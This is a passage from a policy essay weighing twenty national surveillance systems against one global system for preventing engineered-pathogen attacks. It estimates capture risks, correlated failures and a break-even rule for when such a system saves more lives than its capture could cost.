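- *One capture is enough.* If captors could use a single country's system to hide the making of a pathogen that would kill people everywhere, twenty systems are much worse, since the chance of a disaster is 33 per cent instead of 2 per cent.

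Dividing the surveillance system protects the world from permanent tyranny but protects it less well from a single deadly release, which is the case that worries Bostrom most. Someone who fears both would have to decide which is more likely.

The calculation also assumes that the systems are independent, but real ones would probably share chips, software and suppliers. Suppose each system has a 1 per cent chance of capture through a flaw of its own, and a further 1 per cent chance through a flaw that all twenty share. The chance of at least one capture falls to 19 per cent, but the chance of losing all twenty at once rises from practically zero to about 1 per cent, half the global system's risk of capture. The Salt Typhoon hackers entered several telecommunications companies in one campaign, so having many separate operators does not guarantee that a breach will be confined to one.

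The chance of capture might also differ between a global system and a national one. Every intelligence service in the world would have reason to attack a global system, but its owners could afford excellent engineers. Small countries would attract fewer attackers but have less money to spend on security. If each of the twenty national systems had a 5 per cent chance of capture in a year instead of 2 per cent, the chance of losing at least one that year would be 64 per cent.

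Surveillance systems would be truly diverse only if countries bought different equipment and developed different AI models, which would cost considerably more. Rivalry might produce some of this diversity anyway, since China and the United States already distrust each other's chips. This distrust makes a shared system very hard to agree on, but the resulting differences between separate systems could make it harder for anyone to capture them all at once.

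### A break-even rule

A surveillance system helps only if the expected harm it prevents exceeds the expected harm from its capture. Let *p* be the yearly chance of an attack that would succeed without the system, *r* the share of such attacks that the system stops, and *D* the number of people an attack would kill. Let *c* be the yearly chance that someone captures the system, and *H* the number of people the captor would kill. The system saves lives on average only if

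*p* × *r* × *D* > *c* × *H*.

This leaves out the system's financial cost and any abuse by its lawful owners, both of which would make the test harder to pass.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a pathogen attack that would kill two billion people, and the system would stop 80 per cent of such attacks. It would then prevent an average of 16 million deaths a year. If there is also a 2 per cent chance each year that someone captures the system and uses it to kill 500 million people, capture would cause an average of 10 million deaths a year. With these figures, the system prevents more deaths than it causes, but small changes to them can reverse the result.

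| Assumption | Average deaths prevented each year | Average deaths from capture each year | Does the system help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 16 million | 10 million | Yes |
| The chance of capture is 4%, not 2% | 16 million | 20 million | No |
| Clean air and DNA screening have already halved the chance of a successful attack | 8 million | 10 million | No |
| The system stops 40% of attacks, not 80% | 8 million | 10 million | No |
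| Separate enforcement limits a captor to 200 million deaths | 16 million | 4 million | Yes |
| A captor uses the system to hide the release of the same pathogen | 16 million | 40 million | No |

In the original example, the system breaks even at a 3.2 per cent yearly chance of capture. If the captor would use the system to release the pathogen, the break-even chance falls to 0.8 per cent, or one capture in 125 years. The third row also shows that surveillance is worth less when governments have already adopted cheaper protection, because the system then has fewer deaths to prevent while the danger of capture stays the same.

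Nobody has measured any of these inputs. The chance of an attack depends on weapons that may never exist. Staged plots could give a rough estimate of the share of attacks the system would stop, if neither the officers nor the AI could recognize the plots as tests. The harm that someone who seized the system could do is unknown because no one has ever built a complete one.

The chance of capture is unknown, although it looks easiest to estimate because governments already run many wiretapping systems and camera networks. Athens, Salt Typhoon and Tehran do not give a rate, because they are only the cases that people noticed, and nobody has counted the similar systems that stayed secure. To be 95 per cent confident that the yearly chance of capture was below 2 per cent, investigators would need about 150 years of combined experience with no captures, for example from twenty comparable systems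 over seven and a half years. They would also have to be sure of detecting every capture, since the Athens exchanges would have counted as secure during the seven months when somebody was listening to the prime minister.
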